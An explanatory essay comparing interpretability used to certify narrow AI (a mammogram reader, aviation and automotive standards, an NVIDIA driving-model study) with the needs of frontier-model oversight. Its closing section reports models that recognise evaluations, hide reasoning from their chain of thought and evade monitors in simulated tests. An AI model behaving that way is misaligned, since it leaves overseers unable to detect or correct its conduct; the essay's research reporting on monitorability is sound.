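# Whether interpretability built to certify narrow AI models transfers to the oversight of frontier models

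## Narrow models, frontier models and two traditions of explaining them

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model arrives at its outputs. A modern model is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Because nobody writes the model's rules by hand, it may perform very well even though no one, including its developers, can say what procedure it follows. Engineers in medicine, aviation, car-making and industry need to explain models that do one job, largely to satisfy regulators and clients. Developers and outside evaluators of general-purpose models want to know what a model is computing and whether they can trust it. How well the engineers' methods can serve this second purpose depends partly on how different the two kinds of model are.

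### A mammogram reader and a general-purpose model

Transpara, a program from Screenpoint Medical, is a narrow model. AccessGUDID's *DEVICE* record, part of the US government's public register of medical devices, describes it as an aid for physicians reading screening mammograms. Its one task is to find regions that may be cancer and score how suspicious they are. It accepts only two types of breast X-ray exam, from compatible machines.

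Claude Fable 5.1 is a frontier model. Its developer, Anthropic, describes it in the *System Card* (2026) as a large language model for general use, with advances in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. No list of its tasks exists, and users can type in whatever they like. *Position* (Biecek and Samek, 2024) points out that people find applications for frontier models that nobody considered during training.

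The two also differ in whether anyone can check the answer. A biopsy can usually settle whether a woman has breast cancer. Innolitics' *Transpara (2.1.0)*, a page that reproduces the regulator's data, lists a test on 10,207 exams from seven EU countries and the US. On ordinary digital mammograms, the program reached an AUC of 0.960, meaning an exam with cancer gets a higher score than an exam without it about 96 times in 100. A second test set, for a version with temporal analysis, included 643 biopsy-proven cancers. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, cleared the program for its stated uses as substantially equivalent to devices already on the market.

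Some of a frontier model's answers can also be checked, such as a program that can be run against tests. But no equivalent of a biopsy can show whether a model gave its honest best advice. Good test results do not settle this either, because a model may have learned to recognise evaluations and adjust its behaviour to them, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes in its survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

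Finally, Transpara marks an image and a physician decides what to do, whereas frontier models can act themselves. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, an earlier model, trained a scientific model with only high-level human input, and that the new model outperformed one recently published in *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. In its safety tests, the company therefore checks for misaligned actions, such as deception, as well as wrong answers. The contrast is a matter of degree, since a narrow model can steer a car, but the car's designers know in advance what kinds of action it can take.

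### Five kinds of explanation

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, distinguish local explanations, which cover one prediction, from global ones, which cover the model's overall behaviour. Heatmaps are local. When a network flags a mammogram, Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, colours the image according to how strongly each region pushed the output towards "cancer". A red patch might cover a cluster of calcifications. The marks that Transpara draws are part of the program's answer, and a radiologist can check them against the breast, whereas a heatmap is a claim about the network's computation, which the radiologist cannot see. Barez and colleagues stress that such methods indicate which parts of the input mattered, but not how the network represented them or what it did with them.

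When the input is a table of facts instead of an image, the equivalent is a ranked list. SHAP, the best-known method, gives each fact a score, and the scores add up to the difference between this output and the model's average output. If a lending model gives the average applicant 60 points and a particular applicant 45, SHAP might attribute −20 to her debts, +8 to her income and −3 to her short time in the job. An older method, LIME, produces a similar list by fitting a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around that case.

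The applicant may care less about the scores than about what to do next. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the result. For example, she would have got the loan if she had owed 4,000 euros less.

Concept-based explanations use broader features than pixels or table columns, usually ones a person could name. A network that reads mammograms may carry information about "irregular edge" in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an image. After training, an engineer can look for that information with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input. Or the engineer can build the network to score "irregular edge" and "calcification" first and then predict cancer from those scores. A probe can find a concept that the network doesn't use, so showing that the network uses it requires altering the activations and seeing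 whether the output changes.

The word "feature" causes confusion because it has two meanings. In work on ranked lists, it means an item of input, such as income. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka observe that mechanistic researchers use it for a property encoded inside the network, which they define formally as a direction in the space of its activations.

A circuit is a group of such internal parts and the connections through which they carry out a step of the computation. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, give the example of a language model that predicts "B" after the text "ABABA". It can do so through induction heads, in which some components search for an earlier "A" and others attend to whatever came after it. This well-studied circuit is only part of the explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that it leaves open how the model identifies the text as a repeating pattern, and how it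 gets from attending to the earlier "B" to predicting another one.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Any of these explanations can be convincing but wrong. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its result, and plausible if its audience finds it understandable and convincing. Suppose a network has learned to detect cancer from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner of the image. A heatmap highlighting the tumour would satisfy a radiologist but misrepresent how the network detects cancer. A faithful heatmap would highlight the corner, which would look like a malfunction.

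Medical imaging researchers often encourage this confusion by grading an explanation on its overlap with an expert's tumour outline. Biecek and Samek accept such grading in some highly controlled settings but count it among the field's fallacies, because a mismatch may reveal a bad model rather than a bad explanation. An engineer who discards every method that fails to highlight the tumour may therefore discard one that correctly revealed a fault in the model.

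The problem grows with language models, since they produce fluent explanations of their own. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) describes how a system's explanation may still look reasonable when the system errs, which makes the error harder to detect. This can happen with a heatmap over words that fit the wrong answer, or with a chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before answering, which need not match the computation behind the answer. Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness, because researchers can ask people whether an explanation seems reasonable. To measure faithfulness, they need independent evidence of what the model computed, and they usually wanted an explanation because they lacked that evidence.

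### How two communities formed

Early AI programs worked by logical inference and could supply a trace of their steps, but Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that these traces did not meet users' needs. Neural networks offered no comparable trace. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme on explainable AI (XAI). Eleven teams developed explainable models and interfaces, and another studied the psychology of explanation. The explanations were for end users, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's recommendations to pursue, or an operator sending an autonomous vehicle on a mission.

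DARPA therefore wanted experiments on people. The evaluation plan compared users who received full, partial or no explanations, and measured their satisfaction, performance and understanding of the system, and whether they trusted it appropriately. The experiments had 12,700 participants, according to slides on the results available from the National Academies. Meanwhile, companies and researchers were asking for ways to validate models in fields such as medicine, where an error could injure someone. In a rough search of one database, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found two works on explainable AI from 2017, 22 from 2018, and rapid growth after that.

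Mechanistic interpretability started in computer vision, when heatmaps were the dominant method there. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the researcher Chris Olah coined the term to distinguish his work from heatmaps, which people increasingly doubted. The term first appeared in public in 2020, in a series of online articles by OpenAI researchers on the circuits inside an image classifier. Some of those researchers moved to the AI developer Anthropic, and in 2021 the work turned to language models.

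The subject then attracted people from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. Many came because they believed that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding them better could reduce it. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some in the AI safety community opposed publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Barez and colleagues write that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting internal features from models with billions of weights. They trace the techniques back to work on neural networks in the 1980s and on sparse coding in the 1990s.

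### A divide of culture or of substance

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that "mechanistic" has come to describe a researcher's social circle as much as a technique. In its strictest sense, the word refers to finding causal mechanisms inside a network, but people also use it for any study of a network's internals, for anything the mechanistic community produces, and for interpretability in general. The boundary between mechanistic and non-mechanistic work has become hard to defend. In activation patching, researchers replace some of a network's activations and observe the effect. One popular guide classed this technique as mechanistic but classed the paper it credited with the technique as non-mechanistic. Methods similar to the heatmaps that Olah wanted to leave behind are also back in use in mechanistic research.

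Saphra and Wiegreffe's argument is good evidence about a dispute between circuit researchers and a group of academics who had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016, with much the same tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe do not discuss certification, and they grant that circuit analysis was new within computer vision. Their argument therefore does not show that a circuit researcher and an engineer preparing a medical device for approval differ only in culture.

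The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, think the two traditions differ in substance. In their account, explainable AI divides and conquers, matching a method to a particular reader and context, and never explains how the system works as a whole. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heatmap over the label would show where the error came from but not why CLIP relied on the writing and ignored the fruit. Researchers who studied the network systematically found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made it possible to understand the mistake and predict similar ones.

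Their main case is the curve detector that Olah's group found in an image classifier. The circuit spans five early layers and about 50,000 weights. The group traced how neurons combine simple edges into lines and lines into curves, and tested the curve neurons on artificial images to rule out that they responded only to certain curved objects. One member then used the explanation to set the weights of a replacement by hand, which is a more demanding test than any heatmap or ranked list supports. The replacement responded to images much as the original did.

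It is less clear how much of this applies to frontier models. The image classifier was itself a narrow model, and the explanation covers one function in its early layers. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most successful mechanistic explanations still come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. The community most concerned with frontier models has therefore had much of its success under conditions closer to those of the mammogram reader. Kästner and Crook also concede that mechanistic research takes far more time and money. They call the two approaches complementary and say the difference lies in how researchers coordinate their methods, not in the methods themselves. That leaves little to dispute about the tools. The remaining disagreement is over whether an explanation is finished when it answers a given reader's question or when it lets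 an expert predict what the system will do in a situation nobody has tried.

### Justifying a model and questioning it

Biecek and Samek instead divide explanations by purpose. BLUE explanations (from responsiBle, Legal, trUst and Ethics) justify a model to its users, such as a patient or a bank customer, mostly while the model is in service, and they have to be simple. RED explanations (Research, Explore, Debug) help developers and other experts question the model and find its faults, mostly during training. They have to be faithful and useful for fixing things, and can be as complicated as that requires. The colours come from computer security, where a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it.

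Both explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability include RED and BLUE work. Biecek and Samek call SHAP, an explainable AI method, purple because both developers and end users rely on it. They also describe the original LIME paper, with its picture of a misclassified husky, as influential RED work. DARPA's programme served end users, a BLUE audience, but it also aimed to help them know when the system would fail and how to correct it. In mechanistic interpretability, Biecek and Samek classify experiments on editing the facts stored in a language model as RED. But Kästner and Crook give a BLUE reason for the same line of research: laypeople often trust a technology because they believe that someone understands it deeply.

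Auditors fit the scheme least well. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) lists compliance officers and institutional auditors, alongside developers, among the readers of RED explanations. Auditors do need to probe a model for faults, but they often do so to let someone else rely on the model, which is a BLUE purpose. An explanation designed only to reassure would be of little use to them, whether the model reads mammograms or writes software.

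### Three senses of transfer

Interpretability can transfer from narrow models to frontier models in three senses. A method transfers if it still gives faithful explanations, not just output, when researchers apply it to a frontier model. A norm transfers if a rule of good practice carries over, such as the rule that developers should state an explanation's purpose and audience before they choose a technique. A failure transfers if the same mistake recurs, as when evaluators accept an explanation because it looks sensible. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a frontier developer could adopt a heatmap technique from medical imaging without any of the checks that engineers in that field had learned to run on it, importing the method, and quite possibly its failures, without the norms.

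## What certifiers require an explanation to show

Many norms for explaining narrow models come from regulators and standards bodies, which decide what a company must produce before its model can go into service. Explanations are a small part of what they require. Certifiers also want test results, records of how the developer built the model, and a statement of the conditions in which it is meant to work. Official documents often put all of these under "transparency" or "explainability", so a company can meet a transparency rule without explaining any of the model's outputs.

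### Aviation

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, makes the most detailed demands. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of a concept paper for companies that want to use machine learning in aircraft, air traffic control or maintenance. EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with detail and timing suited to the reader.

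Developers want the most detail. They need to connect the model's inputs to its outputs, find where it performs poorly, and detect bias left over from training. Certification authorities want similar detail to support approval and later oversight.

Pilots and air traffic controllers need less detail, but they need explanations in time to act. EASA proposes five attributes for judging these explanations: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. The need for explanation grows with the system's authority. At Level 1A, the lowest level of assistance, EASA considers the existing rules on cockpit design sufficient. From Level 1B, where a system supports decisions, it wants explanations designed for the user. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes one such system, which helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker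 says the crew can trace its reasoning and the pilot still decides. EASA does not expect every explanation to increase trust, since some will warn the pilot that the system has malfunctioned.

Accident investigators examine the system afterwards, so they have to build the explanation themselves from what it recorded. EASA wants the recording to let them reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and identify when communication between the system and crew deteriorated. On an aircraft, the data should be stored in memory that survives a crash.

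Nine objectives in the concept paper concern readers other than end users. Little of the evidence they call for is explanation in the sense of a heatmap or a ranked list.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List the people who need explanations, with their roles and expertise | Documentation |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each group needs | Documentation |
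| EXP-03 | Identify and document methods for explaining the model or its individual outputs | Explanation |
| EXP-04 | Have the system indicate its confidence in its outputs | Measurement |
| EXP-05 | Have the system check that its inputs stay within the declared conditions of use | Monitoring |
| EXP-06 and EXP-07 | Have the system check its outputs and its confidence against set limits | Monitoring |
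| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Record the results of these checks and the data needed to explain behaviour later | Records |

For EXP-03, EASA mentions heatmaps, local approximations and pictures of what activates a network's filters, but only as examples for image networks, and it expects better techniques to emerge. None of the nine objectives requires the applicant to test whether the chosen method is faithful. Under EXP-03 as written, a company could document a heatmap method without showing that the heatmaps match the network's computation.

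EASA relies more on what it calls learning assurance, which is evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the training process and that the model performs well enough on unseen data. EASA considers explanation impractical without that evidence. It also wants explanation methods, because it accepts that learning assurance may leave the inner design of a complex network too opaque.

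None of this is binding yet. On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, to apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal covers explainability and classifies systems by how much authority they have. Public comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reports that EASA had yet to respond to them in September. A second proposal will connect the general framework to the rules for individual areas of aviation, including air traffic controllers' licences and aerodromes, according to EASA's terms of reference.

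EASA also proposes to extend its guidance to systems with more authority. The proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, released in June 2026 with comments due by 12 August, adds Level 3 systems, which may operate with the human user at a distance or absent (EASA, 2026). With nobody present to read an explanation in time, more would depend on what engineers had established beforehand and what investigators could reconstruct later.

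### What a declared domain contributes

EXP-05 refers to the operational design domain (ODD), the declared conditions in which a model is meant to work and in which its developer argues it is safe. EASA separates the whole system's operating conditions from the more detailed ODD of the machine-learning part, because engineers need the extra detail to choose training data.

Suppose a network finds the runway in camera images during landing. Its operational design domain (ODD) might specify daylight, paved runways, visibility above five kilometres and a certain range of approach angles. The developer collects images that cover those conditions, trains the network on some and tests it on others. The test results support claims only about landings within the ODD. In service, a monitor checks that the inputs stay within the ODD. EASA wants the monitor to consider the distribution of inputs as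 well as their range, because a model can encounter permitted conditions in very different proportions from those in its training data.

The ODD also limits what a developer must redo after a change. When a developer puts an approved system into a new installation, EASA tells it to concentrate on variations in the ODD's boundaries and does not expect it to reconsider who needs explanations. If the developer gives the system a new application, all nine objectives apply again. EASA (2026) suggests that other aviation authorities ask applicants to state both the boundaries of use and what the system should not be used for.

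Writing a good ODD is difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into an ODD for the network, and on keeping the two traceable to each other. Mistakes at this stage are serious. If the developer of the runway network overlooks snow, the training data, tests and monitor may all omit it.

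Even so, the ODD explains why certifiers can require so little of explanations. They only need to know whether the model works in the listed conditions, and testing can establish much of that. Frontier developers have no such list, and if they use interpretability to make up for it, the explanations have to support predictions about untested situations, which none of EASA's nine objectives requires.

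### Medicine

American rules on medical software treat test results and explanations almost as alternatives. Software that counts as a medical device needs evidence that it is safe and effective for its intended use, which serves much the same purpose as an ODD. Some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a device, provided they can check the reasons for its advice.

For devices, the main document is the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (7 January 2025), which covers what companies should submit to market an AI-enabled device. It has sections on the user interface and labelling, risk assessment, data management, model development, validation, monitoring and cybersecurity, but none specifically on explaining individual outputs. One appendix covers transparency, and another gives an example of a model card, a short structured summary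 of a model. The FDA also wants evidence on whether a device benefits demographic groups similarly, which a company can supply by testing the device on each group.

In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators issued transparency principles with a similar emphasis. The principles call for companies to clearly describe a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic when that is available. A company that cannot describe its network's logic can therefore still follow them.

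The usual route to market, known as 510(k), does not depend on an explanation either. It requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to an older one, and Transpara took this route. According to the draft guidance, the older device need not use AI. The intended use must be the same, and the AI must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

The guidance is non-binding, and the FDA says that "should" in such documents means a recommendation. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version as a second-tier ("B-list") priority for the year that ended in September 2026.

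The exemption for advice software comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, a program must support a health professional's decision, use permitted kinds of medical information, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the program. The FDA's 2022 guidance on the exemption, which it revised in January 2026, recommended a plain-language description of the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and its clinical validation.

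Here an explanation helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software as a device at all. But the clinician needs reasons that support the advice, and these may differ from how the software produced it. For example, a program might recommend a lower dose of a drug and cite the patient's poor kidney function and a published guideline. A doctor can check both and agree, even if the network arrived at the dose through some unrelated pattern in hospital records. This unfaithful explanation would give the doctor a sound basis for the decision, but it would not reveal that the program might fail with the next patient. Whether such explanations improve clinicians' decisions is a separate empirical question.

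The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images. Transpara could not qualify however good its explanations were, and neither could most of the programs on which researchers have tried heatmaps. The rule in American medicine that gives explanations the most weight therefore does not apply to medical imaging, the field that has produced many of the best-known explanation methods.

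### The EU AI Act and industrial machines

The EU AI Act covers many sectors and entered into force in August 2024. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, one reason for the Act is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so it may be hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly. The Act's main requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components of products, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery, and systems for listed uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring loan applicants.

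Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. The instructions must also describe any technical features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so the Act does not rule out systems that offer no explanation of individual outputs.

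Article 86 comes closer to demanding an explanation. It entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them and are based on a high-risk system's output. The organisation that made the decision must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could presumably do this for a rejected borrower by describing its procedure and the facts that counted against her. The article does not mention the computation inside the model.

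The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission had proposed the amendments in 2025 as part of a campaign to lighten the regulatory burden on businesses and administrations. Separate transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot, have applied since August 2026, but they require only disclosure that AI is involved, not an explanation of how it works. THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) reports that further rules apply from 2 December 2026. The Commission lists one that takes effect that month, a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images.

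*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) explains that industrial machines are no longer subject to the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the separate regulation on machinery. In the meantime, manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani, who are trade union officials, object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

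They illustrate the problem with a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. A worker steps out from behind some boxes, but the system doesn't recognise a person and never brakes. The driver gets no warning that explains the failure, and nobody has a record showing whether the fault lay with, say, the sensors or the training data. A heatmap made at the time might help, but the missing record is the more basic problem, which EASA's recording objective addresses for aircraft.

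### Cars and the chain of cause and effect

Car engineers work with several standards that cover different ways a vehicle can become dangerous. ISO 26262, from 2018, deals with faults, such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448, from 2022, deals with systems that have no fault but are not good enough, such as a camera system that misses pedestrians in glare. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds requirements for AI. Engineers also use AMLAS, 2021 guidance from the University of York that gives a pattern for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. All four bind a manufacturer only where a regulator, contract or customer requires them.

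*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) examines which explanation methods could supply the evidence these four publications call for. Its authors all work for NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for self-driving cars. The paper starts from a passage in ISO/PAS 8800 on how AI errors arise. A triggering condition, such as low sun, activates a weakness in the model. The model then makes an error, such as overlooking a pedestrian, which can spread through the rest of the system until the car fails to brake. Other clauses require a safety analysis that identifies the faults, weaknesses and errors involved.

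SHAP, the most frequent method in a survey of 84 papers on explaining autonomous driving, ranks the factors behind a model's output. For a driving error, it might rank the severity of an image disturbance first, the curvature of the path second and the car's speed third. This ranking does not show whether the disturbance affected the path, the path affected the speed, or something else affected all three. Computing the scores more accurately would improve the ranking but would not supply this causal information. Priyadershi and colleagues call this mismatch between what certifiers require and what SHAP provides the evidence-type gap.

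### Nineteen criteria and six methods

To measure the gap, Priyadershi and colleagues turned the clauses into 19 criteria that a method's output can meet or fail. The criteria cover seven stages in a system's life, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents. The team then scored six classes of method on each criterion: SHAP, Grad-CAM, counterfactuals, structural causal models, causal tracing and chain-of-causation traces. A structural causal model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, plus equations for the size of each effect. Causal tracing is also used to find causal paths. Chain-of-causation traces are short texts from a driving model that give its action, the target and a reason.

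A method gets two points if its type of output inherently satisfies a criterion, one if it partly does and none if it cannot. The score does not depend on the quality of the output. The structural causal model was the only method that did not fail any of the 19 criteria.

| Method | Satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
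| Counterfactuals | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Chain-of-causation traces | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

For each stage, the gap is the best score of a causal method minus the best score of any other method, divided by the maximum possible score. Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum is 8:

- a directed chain from cause to effect;
- a number for the size of the effect;
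- control for confounding, where a third factor produces a misleading association;
- a list of the conditions that trigger the hazard.

The structural causal model satisfies all four criteria and scores 8. Counterfactuals, the best of the non-causal methods, score 3, which is 62.5% lower. They get partial credit for the first criterion, for example, because each counterfactual implies one path from a changed input to a changed result but does not lay out the whole chain.

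Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary at any stage where the gap is at least 30%. Incident investigation and data management also meet that threshold, each with a gap of 50%. At the other four stages, a non-causal method does as well or better. During driving, for example, engineers need a signal that something is wrong, and a chain-of-causation trace and the structural causal model both score 4 out of 6. The criteria for that stage are a signal fast enough to use on the road, the ability to detect anomalies, and a continuously updated indicator of safety. These criteria resemble EASA's monitoring objectives, and a manufacturer could meet them without explaining any decision.

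The three results depend much more on the definition of "causal" than on the arithmetic. Lowering any single score by one step leaves all three gaps above 30%, and the same three stages qualify at any threshold up to 50%. Priyadershi and colleagues use the definition of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who separates questions about association (do large steering errors tend to occur in dark scenes?), intervention (if someone darkened this scene, would the error grow?) and counterfactuals (would this car have stopped if the scene had been brighter?). In their reading, the standards require answers about interventions and counterfactuals, and SHAP can answer only questions about association.

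Engineers often use "cause and effect" more loosely, to mean a well-reasoned account of how a weakness could lead to harm. Safety engineers have long written such accounts by hand, and a SHAP ranking could help them decide what to investigate. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that other readings of the standards would favour causal methods less. Several of their criteria go beyond the wording of the clauses, which do not explicitly require, for example, a numerical effect size or control for confounding at hazard identification. They also did the scoring themselves, although they plan to have outside raters repeat it.

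The narrower finding about SHAP is more reliable, because a ranking doesn't show what causes what, however causation is defined. If a certifier wants to know how a condition leads to a hazard, the engineer has to supply the steps missing from the ranked list.

### The driving pilot

A method can produce the right type of output but the wrong content. A structural causal model with every arrow misplaced would still score 8 out of 8. Priyadershi and colleagues therefore ran three of the six methods on an NVIDIA driving model that turns camera images into a planned path and a chain-of-causation trace. They altered 1,996 real driving clips from an NVIDIA dataset in seven ways, at several severities: brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, rain, motion blur and a blocked sensor. Including the originals, this gave 79,840 cases. They measured how far each alteration moved the planned path, and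 repeated the analysis on ten random splits of the clips.

The structural causal model did poorly. A direct comparison of original and altered clips showed that all seven alterations had an effect, but at the strictest statistical setting the model connected only brightness, darkness and noise to changes in the path. A looser setting added fog, but no setting picked up motion blur, rain or the blocked sensor. An engineer who trusted the model's diagram would therefore have left rain off the list of hazards. Priyadershi and colleagues blame the statistical test, which had trouble with small effects and sparse data.

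Results were worse for diagnosis. When they tried to infer the root cause of an error from signals further along in the system, they were right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% they would have scored by always guessing the most common cause. An investigator would face this task after an accident, when no label identifies what was wrong with the image.

The other two methods also had weaknesses. The SHAP analysis relied on a fitted predictor of the path changes that explained only about 12% of their variation, so its rankings are weak evidence about the driving model itself. The written traces often stayed the same when the path changed. Among 19,461 altered cases with especially large path changes, some part of the trace changed in 48.4%. In the rest, the stated action, target and reason were all unchanged.

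In one such case, the car was approaching a stop signal at low speed in an image with altered brightness. Its planned path moved by more than 32 metres, but the trace did not change. SHAP ranked the brightness alteration eighth, behind features of the path and scene. The structural causal model could identify the alteration when given the label that recorded it, but its learned signal pointed to a downstream symptom. SHAP did better on average, placing the true alteration in its top five in 52.9% of comparable failures. Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that a ranking can help with screening, as long as nobody presents it as the causal evidence that the standards require.

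The pilot tested only one driving model on one dataset, so it cannot show that structural causal models generally perform this badly. It also does not validate the scoring. The methods produced the predicted types of output, but the predictions came from the methods' own descriptions, and Priyadershi and colleagues call the result a sanity check.

The most successful technique in the pilot was the direct comparison of original and altered clips. It arguably answers Pearl's second type of question, about what happens if someone changes something, because Priyadershi and colleagues made the alterations themselves and left the rest of each clip unchanged. They nevertheless class it as correlational. The comparison does not show the steps between the rain and the wrong path, which the standard's chain of cause and effect would have to include. Although it tested the model without explaining it,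 it found the four hazards that the causal diagram missed at its strictest setting.

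## What frontier oversight asks of interpretability

The engineers who tested NVIDIA's driving model could find weaknesses without explaining the model, because they knew which conditions to vary and could measure how far the planned path moved. Frontier developers often have neither a list of conditions to vary nor a measure of success. They still need to decide whether a model is fit to release, notice when it misbehaves in use and, after an incident, work out what happened. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues call these tasks auditing, monitoring and investigation in *Loss of Oversight*, their May 2026 report for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body. The report draws on 25 interviews with experts.

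Interpretability teams now contribute to all three. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team at Anthropic wants to catch misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down, find the causes of unwanted behaviour, and anticipate how training will shape a model. Developers also use interpretability to check whether a model behaves well in a test only because it recognises the test. Most of this is RED work in Biecek and Samek's sense, since experts do it to find faults. But Lindsey also sees a growing need to explain the causes of misalignment to the public, which is closer to BLUE.

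### Why two teams moved away from full reverse-engineering

Anthropic's team used to have the larger goal of breaking a network down into parts people could understand and describing how those parts interact to produce behaviour, as Olah's group had done for the curve detector. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has turned towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, and explained it in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

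DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and was disappointed with the results. SAEs are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few components, each of which researchers hope will represent one concept. The team measured progress by how closely the rewritten activations matched the originals. The match improved, but nobody could say how close it had to be before the components explained anything.

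Practical tasks were more informative. A classifier built on SAE components mostly did no better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, though the team had predicted it would. However, SAEs were good at revealing things nobody was looking for, such as internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a particular person or place.

Some obstacles seem to lie in the networks themselves. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts overlap. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate, which hides what the first one did. Agents are also hard to interpret because their behaviour emerges over many steps of writing, random sampling and calls to outside tools. DeepMind does not rule out that full reverse-engineering could eventually work, but it now treats it as one approach among several. Neel Nanda, who leads its interpretability team, went further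 in an interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, saying he saw no realistic way to understand models well enough to give the "robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability".

The team now starts with a safety goal and chooses a proxy task, a test on today's models whose result should show progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first, including reading what the model writes. Lindsey changed course more in response to demand, because models have misbehaved in ways that developers urgently need to understand, and reading what the models write is becoming less informative.

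### Written reasoning as a weaker guide

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers commonly have one language model review another's actions and chain of thought. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) cites a researcher's view that agents now produce too much activity for people to monitor without AI.

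A chain of thought can fail as evidence in several ways. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility (whether a person can follow the text) from coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its answer). If a model answers a hard algebra problem with one clear sentence and the correct number, the sentence is legible but covers almost none of the reasoning. Neither measure shows whether the written reasoning is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

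Researchers expected some decline. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned that the legibility of these texts might depend on how developers trained models at the time. Models first learn to write from human text. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for results, and with enough of it their reasoning could drift away from language that people can follow. Training a model to produce answers that look good could also affect its reasoning, since many of the same weights produce both. Even careful monitoring could do harm if developers repair the training process each time a chain of thought mentions cheating, because over several models they may select for cheating that the text does not mention.

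By late 2026 several developers and evaluators had measured a decline. AISI gave models maths problems without letting them write out any working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. These times indicate the estimated difficulty of the problems, not how long the models took.

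Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as Lindsey notes. AISI found that recent models evade monitors in simulated tests more often than earlier models did. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

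According to Mills, OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that the company did not intend this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder.

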